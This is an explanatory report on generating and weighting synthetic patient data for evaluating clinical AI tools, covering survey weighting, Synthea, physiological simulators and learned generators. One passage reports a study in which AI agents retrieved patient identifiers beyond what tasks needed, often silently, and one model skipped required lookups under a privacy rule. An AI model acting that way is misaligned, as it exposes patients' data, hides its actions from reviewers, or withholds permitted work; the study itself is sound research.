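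When there are too many characteristics to tabulate every combination, a developer can compare them in pairs. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares survey answers generated by language models with those of real people, including NHANES participants. One of its measures is the average absolute difference between the real and synthetic correlations across all pairs of answers. The study also discards invalid output without repairing it. A developer who does the same should run her checks on the cases that remain, because the output for some kinds of patient may be invalid more often than for others.

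If the mix is wrong, she can weight the cases instead of drawing new ones. Poststratification gives each case a weight equal to its combination's share of the population divided by that combination's share of the test set, so each of the 17 patients with both diseases would count 0.04 ÷ 0.0168 = 2.4 times. This would restore the right overlap, but the result for patients with both diseases would still rest on 17 cases. Raking is simpler and needs only the totals for each characteristic. It adjusts the weights until one characteristic matches, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. It wouldn't change the weights here, because the totals for diabetes and kidney disease are already correct.

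### How SynthAgent uses NHANES

A rich data source does not guarantee a representative set of cases. *SynthAgent* (Aghaee, Asgarian and Jeon, 2026) describes a system from the Toronto company Klick Health that generates synthetic patients with obesity, some of whom also have depression, anxiety, social phobia or binge-eating disorder. The system draws on 12 NHANES cycles from 1999 to 2023, insurance claims of 70,000 de-identified patients with obesity, published case reports, and prevalence figures from several sources, including another large CDC survey.

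The program first draws demographic details and a condition according to the prevalence figures. It then finds the closest match among 10 NHANES participants, whom the team describes as representative, and the three closest matches among 20 patients' claims histories. A language model condenses all this into a blueprint. Other language-model programs write the full profile, add details from case reports on patients of similar age and the same sex, check for contradictions and correct them.

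So the survey data in the simulated patients come from only ten of the thousands of people in the 12 survey cycles. Ten people are too few to show how weight, diet, blood results and mental health occur together. A combination found in 5% of people with obesity would be absent from a random ten about 60% of the time. The paper also does not mention survey weights. According to CDC's guide, even correctly weighted pooled cycles describe the population at the midpoint of the period, which here is about 2011. The claims histories belong to other people, and matching them to a survey participant by similarity raises the same problem as attaching Boston laboratory results to an NHANES profile.

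Aghaee and colleagues produced 30 blueprints and had four language models turn each into a full patient profile, for a total of 120. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each profile individually out of 100, deducting points for missing information, contradictions and medical implausibility. The average score was 76.3 for profiles by GPT-5, 76.2 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 71.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67.8 for DeepSeek-R1. Aghaee and colleagues report no comparison between the mix of patients and any population, and they acknowledge that their evaluation did not include external clinical validation. A developer could use the profiles to explore how a tool handles varied patients with obesity, but not to estimate how often it would fail among Americans with obesity.

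### Why the mix changes the result

Consider a tool that detects a disease with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90% of the people who have the disease and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. The chance that a flagged person really has the disease, called the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence:

predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

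| Prevalence | Ill people per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The tool is the same in every row. If a developer tests it on equal numbers of ill and healthy cases, nine out of ten alarms will be right, but if she releases it where 1% of users are ill, more than nine out of ten will be wrong. To predict the share of correct alarms after release, she can measure sensitivity on the ill cases and specificity on the healthy ones, then put both into the formula with the real prevalence.

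This works only if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, and often they are not. Oh and colleagues trained a simple model to predict diabetes from age and body mass index and measured its AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random person with diabetes above a random person without it. The proportion of people with diabetes does not directly affect this measure. The AUROC was 0.743 among the NHANES participants as recruited, but 0.775 when each pair of people counted in proportion to their survey weights. This is probably because older people made up a larger share of the participants than of the population, and age is less useful for predicting who has diabetes when most of the people being compared are old.

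### Oversampling on purpose

Testers who deliberately include extra cases of one kind, as Verily did with urgent cases, can weight the results to correct for the imbalance. NHANES does this for the groups it oversamples.

Suppose complicated cases make up 67% of a 1,000-case test but 20% of cases in the population, and a tool is right on 75% of complicated cases and 95% of routine ones. The raw score is 0.67 × 75% + 0.33 × 95%, or about 82%. The population-weighted score is 0.20 × 75% + 0.80 × 95% = 91%. The tester can also calculate the weighted score from individual cases by giving each complicated case a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.67, or about 0.30, and each routine case a weight of 0.80 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.42.

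The correction reduces precision only slightly in this example. The 95% margin of error on the weighted score is about 2.0 points, compared with 1.8 for a representative set of the same size. For complicated cases alone, the margin is 3.3 points instead of 6.0, because the set contains 670 of them rather than 200.

To weight test results to match a population, the tester needs to know the share of complicated cases in that population and sort test cases and real patients by the same rule. The complicated cases in the test must also resemble those in real life. Weighting cannot account for a kind of patient missing from the test.

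*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents Amazon's test for AI assistants that book appointments, refill prescriptions and advise patients. To build each of the test's 1,200 scenarios, a program draws a medical condition, its severity, the patient's request, an age group, sex, gender, a preferred form of care and a personality. Each is drawn independently of the others, with adjustable probabilities. A language model then writes a patient to fit, with medicines, an address, insurance and a short clinical story, and labels the scenario by complexity. It labelled 67% of the scenarios complicated, 19% chronic, 12% regular and 2% infeasible.

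Because the draws are independent, about 24 of the scenarios are infeasible. A child may have a disease of old age, for example, or a male patient may be pregnant. Vatanparvar and colleagues kept these scenarios to test whether an assistant notices the contradiction, and weaker models often did not. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 3.35 out of 5 for safety on regular scenarios and 2.67 on infeasible ones. Infeasible scenarios make up 2% of the test, so they lower the model's overall safety score by only about 0.01.

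Combinations that are possible but appear far too often, such as young adults with a disease that mostly affects the old, are harder to spot. Clinicians rated the realism of the patient profiles at 4.91 out of 5, but they judged one profile at a time. Each of the 79 conditions makes up between 0.7% and 2.2% of the test, so common and rare illnesses appear at similar rates.

The paper states that the mix reflects "deliberate design choices rather than a natural case mix". About 40% of the patients are transgender and 9% are non-binary, far more than in any general population. If 1% of patients were transgender, a representative set of 1,200 would include only 12, too few to show whether assistants treat them differently. With the larger numbers, the team found that nine of the ten models got their lowest helpfulness score on transgender patients, although the differences were small (at most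 0.19 points).

The mix also affects comparisons between models, because different cases are hard for different models. The strongest models did better on complicated scenarios than on regular ones, and the weakest did worse. Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall score, averaged 4.18 on mild cases and 4.29 on severe ones. Qwen3-Next-80B, which had the lowest, averaged 3.17 and 3.00, so the gap between them was 1.01 points on mild cases and 1.29 on severe ones. With more mild and regular cases in the mix, Claude would still lead, but by a smaller margin.

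These results would be difficult to reweight to a real population because a language model decided which scenarios were complicated, and no health survey uses that label. A developer who wants to reweight results later should define complexity by something that surveys also record, such as the number of diagnosed conditions or regular medicines.

### Cases scaled to national service counts

The mix of diagnoses in a Polish test set came from national health service records. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) used the set to compare Doctorina, a commercial AI system that consults with patients by text, with eight physicians and four general-purpose language models. Six of the nine authors have ties to Doctorina, but clinicians from outside the company wrote the cases.

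The team started with the number of patients recorded under each main diagnosis in 2024 by Poland's National Health Fund, the public insurer. They removed administrative codes, codes that name only a symptom, and codes with fewer than five patients. They then selected the most common remaining diagnoses and scaled their frequencies down to 150 cases. For each case, a clinician wrote an opening complaint, a bank of facts that a simulated patient could reveal when asked, and the reference answers. The protocol required that clinician and two others to approve every field.

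Doctorina's leading diagnosis matched the reference answer in 82.0% of cases, and the physicians' matched in 57.0%. Among the general-purpose models, Kimi K3 reached 78.7%, Claude Opus 5 74.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.7%. The physicians each worked through 30 cases in a single session of about six hours, without reference materials. The team ran Doctorina four times and excluded two runs because they came from a different version of the software. Of the remaining two, it used the run with fewer technical failures for its main result. In the other run, Doctorina's lead over the physicians was 23.7 percentage points instead of 25.0.

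How large that advantage is depends on the mix of easy and hard cases.

| Complexity | Cases | Doctorina | Physicians | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (lowest) | 97 | 83.5% | 63.9% | 19.6 |
| Level 2 | 38 | 78.9% | 47.4% | 31.5 |
| Level 3 (highest) | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43.3 |
| All | 150 | 82.0% | 57.0% | 25.0 |

With equal numbers of cases at each level, the difference would be about 31 points. The top level has only 15 cases, and Nkansah and colleagues note that the data are compatible with the same difference at every level. The records do not include the method for assigning levels, so no one can tell what share of real Polish patients belongs to each.

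The scaling could only be rough, because the 150 cases cover 128 diagnosis codes. With one case for each code, only 22 are left to reflect that some illnesses are far more common than others. The score is therefore closer to an average over diagnoses than an average over patients. The health fund's counts determined only the diagnoses. The set has 82 female and 68 male patients, 16 patients under 18 and nine aged 75 or over, and 119 cases mention another illness. The paper does not report matching sex, age or additional illnesses to Polish patients.

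### Illness or care received

Service counts include only care that people received and that someone coded, so they miss anyone who was ill but never saw a doctor. According to figures that the Polish government sent to parliament, the Sejm, 28.7 million people had a primary care consultation in 2025. Other numbers in the same document imply that about 34 million were registered for primary care, so roughly one in six had no consultation that year. Many of them were presumably healthy, but some were ill and stayed at home.

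Access to care also affects the counts. Poland's Supreme Audit Office, NIK, found that the number of services per eligible person and waiting times differed widely between provinces. For many types of care, the differences in services grew between 2021 and 2023. If a province has few specialists, fewer of its people will have a diagnosis that only a specialist makes, even if the disease is just as common there.

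Counting consultations would also produce a different mix of cases from counting patients. The 28.7 million patients had 199.7 million consultations, or about seven each. Someone who sees a doctor every month about diabetes counts once in a table of patients and twelve times in a table of consultations. Consultations would be the more natural unit for an AI system that handles them, and counting them would give more weight to chronic illness than Nkansah and colleagues' source does.

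Their source has two further limits as a guide to primary care. Its title refers to patients with any service reported under a given main diagnosis and does not mention primary care, so the counts may include people treated only by specialists or in hospital. The team also removed codes that name only a symptom, which left out consultations that end without a diagnosis. An AI system that always names a disease would do badly on patients who come in with a headache or tiredness and leave with advice to wait.

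NHANES avoids part of this problem because a participant with high blood pressure counts as hypertensive even if no doctor has diagnosed her. But the 12.1% figure for diabetes in Oh and colleagues' analysis is based on whether participants said a doctor had diagnosed them, so it also misses undiagnosed disease. To include undiagnosed patients in a test set, a developer has to define diabetes by the survey's blood test results.

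A count of the care provided in Polish clinics is a reasonable target for a tool that will assist doctors there, if it covers the right clinics and counts visits. For an app that people use at home before deciding whether to seek care, this count leaves out the people who decide not to.

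## Generating whole patient records by simulation or from learned patterns

Drawing patients from population shares gives each one an age, a sex and a list of conditions. A tool that summarises charts needs more, because it reads visits, test results and prescriptions in the order they happened. Developers generate such histories in three main ways. Rule-based simulators use written rules about illness and care to determine what happens to an invented patient. Mechanistic simulators solve equations that describe part of the body, such as the heart. Learned generators are statistical models fitted to real records.

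### One patient in Synthea

Synthea, the best-known rule-based simulator, is free software maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It creates residents for a chosen region from local statistics, then simulates each resident's life from birth until death or the present day. *The validity of synthetic clinical data* tests a ready-made Synthea population of more than a million people in Massachusetts against real measures of care quality. It reports that the statistics used to create this population included racial mix, median age, household income and the share of graduates.

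Each disease has a module, which works like a flow chart. *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development* (Kramer, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a module's two main parts, states and transitions. A state is a point in the patient's history, such as the onset of a disease or a clinic visit. A transition leads from one state to the next, whether always, with a set probability, or only if a condition holds.

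The example below follows an invented woman through a simplified module for an overactive thyroid. Her signs are unclear, so her doctor orders an antibody test for Graves' disease, a common cause.

| State | What happens | What the exported record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | She enters the module at birth | Nothing |
| Delay | The module waits until she is 34 | Nothing |
| Condition onset | Graves' disease begins | Nothing until a doctor diagnoses it |
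| Symptom | Her heart races and she loses weight | Symptoms, if the user has turned on their export |
| Encounter | She sees a doctor | A dated visit |
| Observation | Her antibody level is high | A coded laboratory result |
| Medication order | The doctor prescribes a thyroid drug | A coded prescription |
| Encounter end | The visit closes | The end time |
| Terminal | The module stops, while others continue | Nothing |

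Each transition a patient takes in a module is chosen at random, using set probabilities. In the medical summary of Graves' disease that Kramer and colleagues compiled, 98% of patients have high antibodies. Those with a normal result then have a scan of how much iodine the thyroid absorbs, which shows the typical pattern in 95% of cases. Of 10,000 patients tested this way, a module would diagnose 9,800 from the blood test and 190 of the other 200 from the scan, leaving 10 without a diagnosis. This assumes that the scan works as well in people with normal antibodies as in those with high antibodies. If people with normal antibodies tend to have milder disease, the scan may miss more of them, and the module will not reflect this unless its author writes a separate rule.

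The same problem arises between diseases. One Synthea module can respond to another, for example by reading an attribute (a fact about the patient that the other module has stored), but only if an author has written that link into the rules. An overactive thyroid raises the risk of an irregular heartbeat. If no rule links the two, synthetic patients with an overactive thyroid will have irregular heartbeats no more often than other synthetic patients of the same age and sex.

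### Extracting and drafting the rules

Clinicians and Synthea specialists usually write modules together, which is slow. Synthea had fewer than 90 validated modules when Kramer and colleagues wrote their paper. Two projects from 2025 tried to speed up module writing.

Appenzeller, Terzer and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data*, derived a module from German cancer registry data on 1,441 people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Their program put each patient's diagnosis, operations, drug treatment, radiotherapy and death in order. For every pair of consecutive events, it recorded how often the step occurred and how long it took, then used these figures to set the module's transition probabilities and delays. The module has 418 states.

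The team generated about 100,000 patients and compared them with the real ones. Most tumour sites appeared about as often as in the real data, and the largest gap was 2–3 percentage points. Men made up 52% of the synthetic patients but about 60% of the real ones, because the team had left Synthea on its default population, Massachusetts. The average age at diagnosis was 2.5% to 12.5% too low, depending on the tumour site.

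Appenzeller and colleagues attribute the age error to their use of a symmetrical bell curve, which cannot reproduce the lopsided spread of real ages. That would explain a lower median, but a bell curve with the right mean should leave the mean unchanged. Another possible cause is that Synthea stops simulating lives at the present day. A synthetic person who is now 40 and due to fall ill at 65 never becomes a case, so early diagnoses are over-represented.

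To keep the module manageable, the program used only the first treatment of each type. A synthetic patient can therefore have at most one operation, even if real patients in the registry had two. The module also reproduces gaps in the registry, such as patients with no recorded treatment or death, so it models the registry's records, which do not quite match the course of the disease.

Aggregated rules do not automatically protect privacy either. The team removed rare tumour sites so that every combination of sex, site and survival status covered at least 14 people. This check did not include treatment sequences, and some of the 418 states may be based on very few patients.

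Kramer and colleagues at MITRE had language models write a module instead. They first asked three models from mid-2024 to write one for an overactive thyroid without further guidance. GPT-4o's version gave the disease to the entire population at birth because it had no delay after the initial state. Gemini 1.5 Pro's version had no working transitions. All three modules, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, contained wrong medical codes.

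The team then supplied technical documentation, example modules and a list of numbered medical statements drawn from clinical guidelines. They still had to calculate the disease rates for different groups by hand. A program checked each draft for structural errors, and Claude scored how well it implemented every statement. The drafting model received the worst problems and revised its draft, for ten rounds. The final modules by Claude and Gemini scored near 100%.

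A Synthea expert nevertheless found that neither module was ready for use. One repeated the onset of the disease, the other lacked some transitions, and both still contained invented medical codes. The high scores therefore mainly showed that the modules followed the list of statements. The team also did not generate a population to check whether the disease appeared at the right rate. Newer language models would probably make fewer coding errors, but someone would still have to check that rate.

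### Two tests that use Synthea patients

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that asks patients follow-up questions before a chatbot answers. The team used Synthea to generate 4,884 synthetic residents of Florida, but the scored test used 1,034 cases from 451 of them. Each case had about eight symptoms, and the team hid roughly half. The program could ask up to five yes-or-no questions, which a second program answered from the full list of symptoms.

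Five language models ranked the exact diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases with the questions, and in 0.6% to 11.0% without them. Part of this gap is probably due to wording, because an answer counted as exact only if it matched Synthea's name for the disease, and the questioning program gave the models a list of named candidates. When related diagnoses also counted, the ranges were 78.8% to 80.6% with the questions and 27.2% to 45.9% without them, so the questions still helped a great deal.

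The mix of cases was very narrow, with viral sinusitis, viral sore throat and acute bronchitis making up 67.8% of the test. A program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29.0%, higher than any model scored without the questions. The symptoms came from Synthea's rules and the simulated patient never gave a wrong answer, so the results may not hold for people who describe their symptoms vaguely.

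A second test depends much less on medical realism. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) examines whether AI agents look up patients' identities when they don't need to. The team generated 100 patients with Synthea and replaced names, addresses and other identifiers with traceable fakes. The agents had one tool for identifiers and two for clinical data. Five of the nine tasks, such as grading kidney function, needed no identifiers. Lee and colleagues counted it as silent access when an agent retrieved identifiers for these tasks anyway but left them out of its answer.

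The 374,000 trials used prompts that ranged from encouraging the agent to use every tool to imposing a strict privacy policy. Under all prompts except the encouraging one, DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved identifiers unnecessarily in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. About half of this access, or slightly less, was silent, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed it. Claude Opus 4.8 never retrieved identifiers unnecessarily, but under one privacy instruction it also skipped 15.4% of the lookups that other tasks required.

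The paper's abstract reports no unnecessary access by GPT-5.5 either, which is true only for the two prompts that set a limit. GPT-5.5 retrieved identifiers in 20.9% of trials when the prompt encouraged it to use every tool, and in 0.5% when the prompt set no limit.

Synthetic records suit this test because the team knew every identifier and could search the answers for each one. A realistic mix of diseases would have added little. But identifiers are easier to separate from clinical data in Synthea's coded records than in real doctors' notes, which may name the patient in the middle of a sentence. The invented Social Security numbers also fell in a range that the US government can issue, so some could belong to real people.

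### Simulating a heartbeat

Mechanistic simulators calculate measurements from equations. *ECGSYN* (McSharry and Clifford, 2003), a small example released on PhysioNet, produces an artificial electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Each normal beat in an ECG has five peaks and dips, called P, Q, R, S and T.

In the model, a point travels around a circle, and one lap is one heartbeat. The height of the point, z, is the ECG signal. As the point passes five fixed angles, the equation pushes it up or down:

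dz/dt = −Σ aᵢ Δθᵢ exp(−Δθᵢ² ÷ 2bᵢ²) − (z − z₀).

The sum runs over the five waves. Δθᵢ is the angle between the point and wave i, aᵢ sets the wave's size and bᵢ sets its width. The last term pulls the signal back towards its baseline, z₀. The point moves at a speed of 2π ÷ T, where T is the length of the current beat in seconds.

Real heartbeats are slightly irregular, so the program varies T from beat to beat. By default it combines a slow rhythm of 0.1 cycles per second, linked to waves in blood pressure, with a faster one of 0.25, which matches 15 breaths a minute. The user chooses the ratio of their strengths. Some researchers measure this ratio in real ECGs as a sign of how the nervous system is controlling the heart.

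The user of an electrocardiogram simulator sets the true ratio of low- to high-frequency power in heart rate variability, which no one can know for a real recording. In *Open-source software for generating electrocardiogram signals*, McSharry and Clifford set this ratio to 0.5, generated many signals and estimated the ratio from each. With fewer than 512 samples per second, the estimates were much too low. Their software, ECGSYN, defaults to 256, so someone who evaluates a method for measuring the ratio with the default settings could blame the method for an error caused by the sampling rate.

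PhysioNet's *ECGSYN* page lists settings such as heart rate, wave shape and beat-to-beat variation, but none for diseases. A user can flatten the T wave, but the program will not link that change to low potassium or add a matching blood test. It can supply an ECG signal for a patient record, but the rest of the record has to come from another source.

### A diabetes simulator in place of animal tests

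People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. An artificial pancreas measures their blood sugar with a sensor, calculates an insulin dose and delivers it through a pump. A faulty dosing program could kill someone, so developers used to test these programs on animals before trying them on people.

The universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator for this purpose. Its equations follow sugar from the stomach through the gut and blood into the tissues, and insulin from under the skin into the blood (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). The model has 26 adjustable parameters, such as how strongly insulin acts on the liver. The team created 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children by choosing different values for these parameters. According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support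 of In Silico Clinical Trials*, the values follow a joint distribution instead of varying independently.

The simulator also adds sensor errors and the delay before injected insulin takes effect. This allows tests of failures that would be unethical to try on a patient. In one run, a pump emptied its full 300-unit reservoir at top speed. The blood sugar of a virtual patient very sensitive to insulin took 37.5 minutes to fall from 110 to 70 mg/dl, the usual threshold for low blood sugar. For a patient with low sensitivity, this took more than two hours.

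The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator on 18 January 2008 as a substitute for animal tests of such dosing programs. On 17 April it allowed a trial in people based entirely on simulated results, according to a presentation by one of the developers, Cobelli (2022). Kovatchev and colleagues list three checks on the virtual patients:

- They reproduced how much the effect of a dose of insulin varies among real children and adults.
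- They reproduced the sugar levels of children in a clinical trial.
- They reproduced the sugar levels of adults in whom researchers had deliberately caused moderately low blood sugar.

The team compared simulated sensor errors with those of 56 real sensors worn by 28 patients and found no significant difference. The paper gives figures for this check but not for the other three. It is the developers' account, so it does not explain which evidence persuaded the FDA.

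The acceptance covered only certain tests that come before human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues warn that a good result in simulation does not guarantee one in people. They also point out that the model kept insulin sensitivity constant over the day, although it can change in real patients.

Cobelli, Maran and colleagues report in *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (2010) that, in an early human trial, automatic dosing reduced episodes of low blood sugar at night from 23 to 5 and increased the time in the target range from 64% to 78%. But in later trials, real patients had low blood sugar much more often than the simulator's virtual patients, according to *The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014). The simulator had therefore underestimated one of the main dangers it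 was supposed to reveal, and its developers revised it.

Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) explain in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that a further version extended the simulator's valid use from a single meal to a single day. Its validity also depends on the task. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* uses ten of the virtual adults to study programs that predict blood sugar. The FDA accepted the simulator for testing programs that control blood sugar, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the virtual patients are suitable for testing predictions.

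### Fitting a generator to real records

A developer who has many real records can fit a model to them without writing any rules about disease. One option is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which characteristics depend directly on which others. With arrows from age to diabetes and from both to kidney disease, the model is

p(age, diabetes, kidney disease) = p(age) × p(diabetes | age) × p(kidney disease | age, diabetes).

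To fit the model, a program or an expert chooses the arrows, and the program then estimates each rate from the records. To generate a patient, the program samples the characteristics in the order of the arrows.

The number of rates doubles with each yes-or-no characteristic a disease depends on. Ten characteristics require 2¹⁰, or 1,024, rates, so 5,000 records would leave about five patients for each. Developers therefore leave out some arrows, and each missing arrow can remove a real relationship, as in the similar model NVIDIA used to generate fictional Koreans. *Synthetic data in health care* lists a related tool, synthpop, which generates a table one column at a time and predicts each column from earlier ones.

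A generative adversarial network trains two neural networks against each other. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a synthetic record, and the discriminator, D, estimates the probability that a record is real. D is trained to increase

average of log D(real record) + average of log(1 − D(G(z))),

and G is trained to reduce it by producing records that D mistakes for real ones. After many rounds, the developer discards D and uses G to generate patients. Kuo and colleagues made their synthetic sepsis and low-blood-pressure patients from Boston intensive-care records in this way.

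The typical failure is mode collapse, in which the generator G produces a few common kinds of patient convincingly but few or none of the rare ones. This can happen because nothing in G's task directly requires it to cover rare patients. To detect it, a developer has to count how often rare conditions appear in the whole set of generated records.

A sequence model treats a medical history as a language model treats text. It learns to predict each diagnosis, test or drug code from the codes before it:

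p(history) = p(c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁) × p(c₃ | c₁, c₂) × …

The program creates a patient by drawing a code, adding it to the history and repeating. HALO, the generator that Rao and colleagues discuss, builds a history visit by visit, and code by code within each visit. This preserves the order of events, which a simple table of characteristics loses.

Small errors add up over a long history. If each code has an independent 0.1% chance of contradicting something earlier, about 18% of histories with 200 codes will contain at least one contradiction (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). A model trained on real records may also repeat an unusual patient's history almost unchanged. Training methods that limit this leakage usually reduce accuracy.

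### Combinations that the source never contained

In an invented example, the source data include 100 people aged 70, of whom ten have gout, five have glaucoma (an eye disease), and none has both. Even if the two diseases are unrelated, about 58% of such samples would contain no one with both, so the absence is only weak evidence that the diseases are related. A program that copies whole rows will never produce a 70-year-old with both diseases. A Bayesian network with no arrow between the diseases will give both to 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the 70-year-olds it generates, which is probably closer to the true rate.

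Some combinations are missing because they are impossible, and the same independence can produce records that contain them. How these records arise, and what a developer can do about them, depends on the generator.

| Generator | How a new combination can arise | How to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Synthea | Separate modules each cause a condition | Add a rule that blocks it |
| Mechanistic simulator | The user chooses new parameter values | Restrict the values |
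| Bayesian network | No arrow links the conditions | Add an arrow and set the rate to zero |
| Adversarial network | New random numbers lead to a new mixture of features | Filter the finished records |
| Sequence model | An unlikely code still has a small probability | Block the code or filter the finished records |

A generator can also omit combinations that its source data contained. For example, Appenzeller and colleagues' module cannot produce a patient with two operations, even if the registry contains such patients.

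Kramer and colleagues argue that learned generators are limited to the patients and medical practice in their source data, while Synthea can be used to explore changes in care. They are not neutral, because they are affiliated with MITRE, which maintains Synthea, but the distinction is real. A developer can add a new drug to a Synthea module on the day it is approved, whereas a learned generator needs records of people who took it. The simulated outcome still depends on the effect the developer wrote into the rule, so it cannot show how well the drug works.

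In *Data-driven approach for creating synthetic electronic medical records*, Buczak, Babin and Moniz (2010) created synthetic records of an outbreak of tularemia, a rare bacterial infection, to test programs that detect outbreaks. They found patterns of care in real records of similar health problems and adapted them to the synthetic patients. This is a reasonable compromise for checking whether a program raises an alarm, as long as the borrowed care resembles what tularemia patients would receive.

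Whether a generator should produce a new combination therefore depends on why the source lacks it. If the source is too small to include the combination, as with gout and glaucoma, it belongs in the test, although its frequency is uncertain. If the source excludes a whole group, as MIMIC-IV excludes newborns, a generator fitted to it has no basis for producing records for that group. Impossible combinations are useful only for testing whether a tool detects the contradiction, which is how Amazon's test of AI assistants used infeasible patients.

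Software cannot reliably tell these situations apart, because the count in the source data is zero in each. A developer can use a program to flag every synthetic patient whose combination of conditions is absent from the source, then ask a clinician whether such a patient could exist. Developers who keep flagged cases should report the tool's results on them separately, because the source gives no direct evidence of how common such patients are.

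## Turning a record into a test case with a reference answer

Generators usually produce a row of values or a list of dated codes, but many AI tools read clinicians' prose or talk to patients. Developers so use a language model to write up each record, and the model has to invent whatever the record leaves out. Every case also needs a reference answer, and how developers obtain it can make the case easier or harder.

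### One record in three forms

Rabaey, Arno and colleagues (2024), in *SynSUM*, created 10,000 synthetic visits to a family doctor, about two-thirds of them for respiratory symptoms. An expert drew a Bayesian network linking 16 characteristics, such as lung conditions, diagnoses, symptoms and treatment, and set most of its probabilities from experience and Belgian demographics. Some symptoms have too many possible causes for anyone to fill in a rate for every combination. For those, the network assumes that each cause acts independently:

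P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₀ is the chance that something outside the network causes the symptom, and each other p is the chance that a particular one of the patient's conditions does. For breathlessness, the expert chose 0.05 for p₀, 0.9 for asthma and 0.3 for pneumonia. The probability that a patient with both diseases is breathless is therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.70, or 93%.

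An invented patient from this network might have asthma and pneumonia, with breathlessness, a cough and a high fever but no chest pain or runny nose. The record contains no age or sex because the network does not include them. A language model could write up the record in three ways.

| Form | Invented example | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | A 34-year-old woman with asthma has a cough, a high fever and shortness of breath. | Age and sex |
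| Clinical note | Unwell for eight days. Temperature 39.2 °C, oxygen saturation 93%, crackles at the base of the right lung. | Duration, measurements and examination findings |
| Simulated patient | "I have to stop halfway up the stairs. I thought it was just my asthma." | The stairs, her own explanation, and silence about the fever until someone asks |

When a model writes a vignette, it adds personal details about the patient. When Rabaey and colleagues tried out their prompts, GPT-4o often described the same 34-year-old woman, so they told it to leave out age and sex. A developer who has matched the ages in a test set to a population has to include each patient's age in the prompt, or the model may substitute the age it tends to use by default.

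The model also adds evidence when it writes a clinical note. The SynSUM records contain no physical examination, so GPT-4o invented all the examination findings. Five family doctors rated 30 of the notes out of 5. They scored the invented examinations lower for realism than the patient histories (4.15 compared with 4.53), often because a note included a test that seemed unnecessary. They rated clinical accuracy at 4.92, but an accurate finding can still change the case. Crackles in one lung point to pneumonia more strongly than anything in the invented record above, so adding them makes the diagnosis easier. For the 3,629 patients with no respiratory symptoms, GPT-4o also invented the reason for the visit, such as back pain or a rash.

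Simulating a hospital stay requires much more invention. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the data science team at NHS England built to test tools such as discharge summarisers. The team takes only basic details such as age and gender from a British version of Synthea, and the reason for admission from a hand-picked list. GPT-4o then generates the patient's medicines, medical history, ward and length of stay, writes a timeline of events, and turns each event into a note.

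At first, GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy. The team now samples allergies at their national rates and puts the result in the prompt. Other defaults are harder to notice because each note is longer than the event description it is based on, so it contains details that no earlier step specified. A second prompt checks that the note includes everything in the event description, but it allows additions that are consistent with the event. The program can then add typing errors, at a different rate for each fictional staff member. The released set has 70 patients with 20 to 50 notes each. Clinicians who commented on drafts during development complained of wordy notes and of sepsis with no identified cause, but they did not review the released set.

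Rewriting can also remove information. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 real chest X-ray reports. The versions written as clean teaching examples were on average 3.7 times as long as the originals, yet lacked 29.3% of their medical terms. This figure may be too high, because the matching program could count a synonym as a loss. Among the 94 reports that expressed uncertainty, using words such as "possible" or "cannot exclude", the rewritten versions had on average 26.4% fewer such expressions. At least half of the 94 lost none, so the losses in the others were large. Removing the radiologist's uncertainty from a report makes the task easier for a tool that reads it.

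A simulated patient needs behaviour as well as facts. *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a "patient packet", a synthetic record from a modified version of Synthea. It lists diagnoses, medicines, test results and vital signs over time, but contains no notes. A program turns the packet's events into memories and gives each an importance score and 27 emotion scores, for feelings such as fear and relief. After every message from the AI doctor, a language model updates the patient's emotions, which influence what the patient remembers and chooses to withhold. The packet contains no emotional information, so the difficulty of the interview depends largely on the model that plays the patient.

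### Three origins of the reference answer

A developer can set the reference answer before anyone writes the case, ask clinicians to assign it after reading the finished case, or take it from what happened to a real patient.

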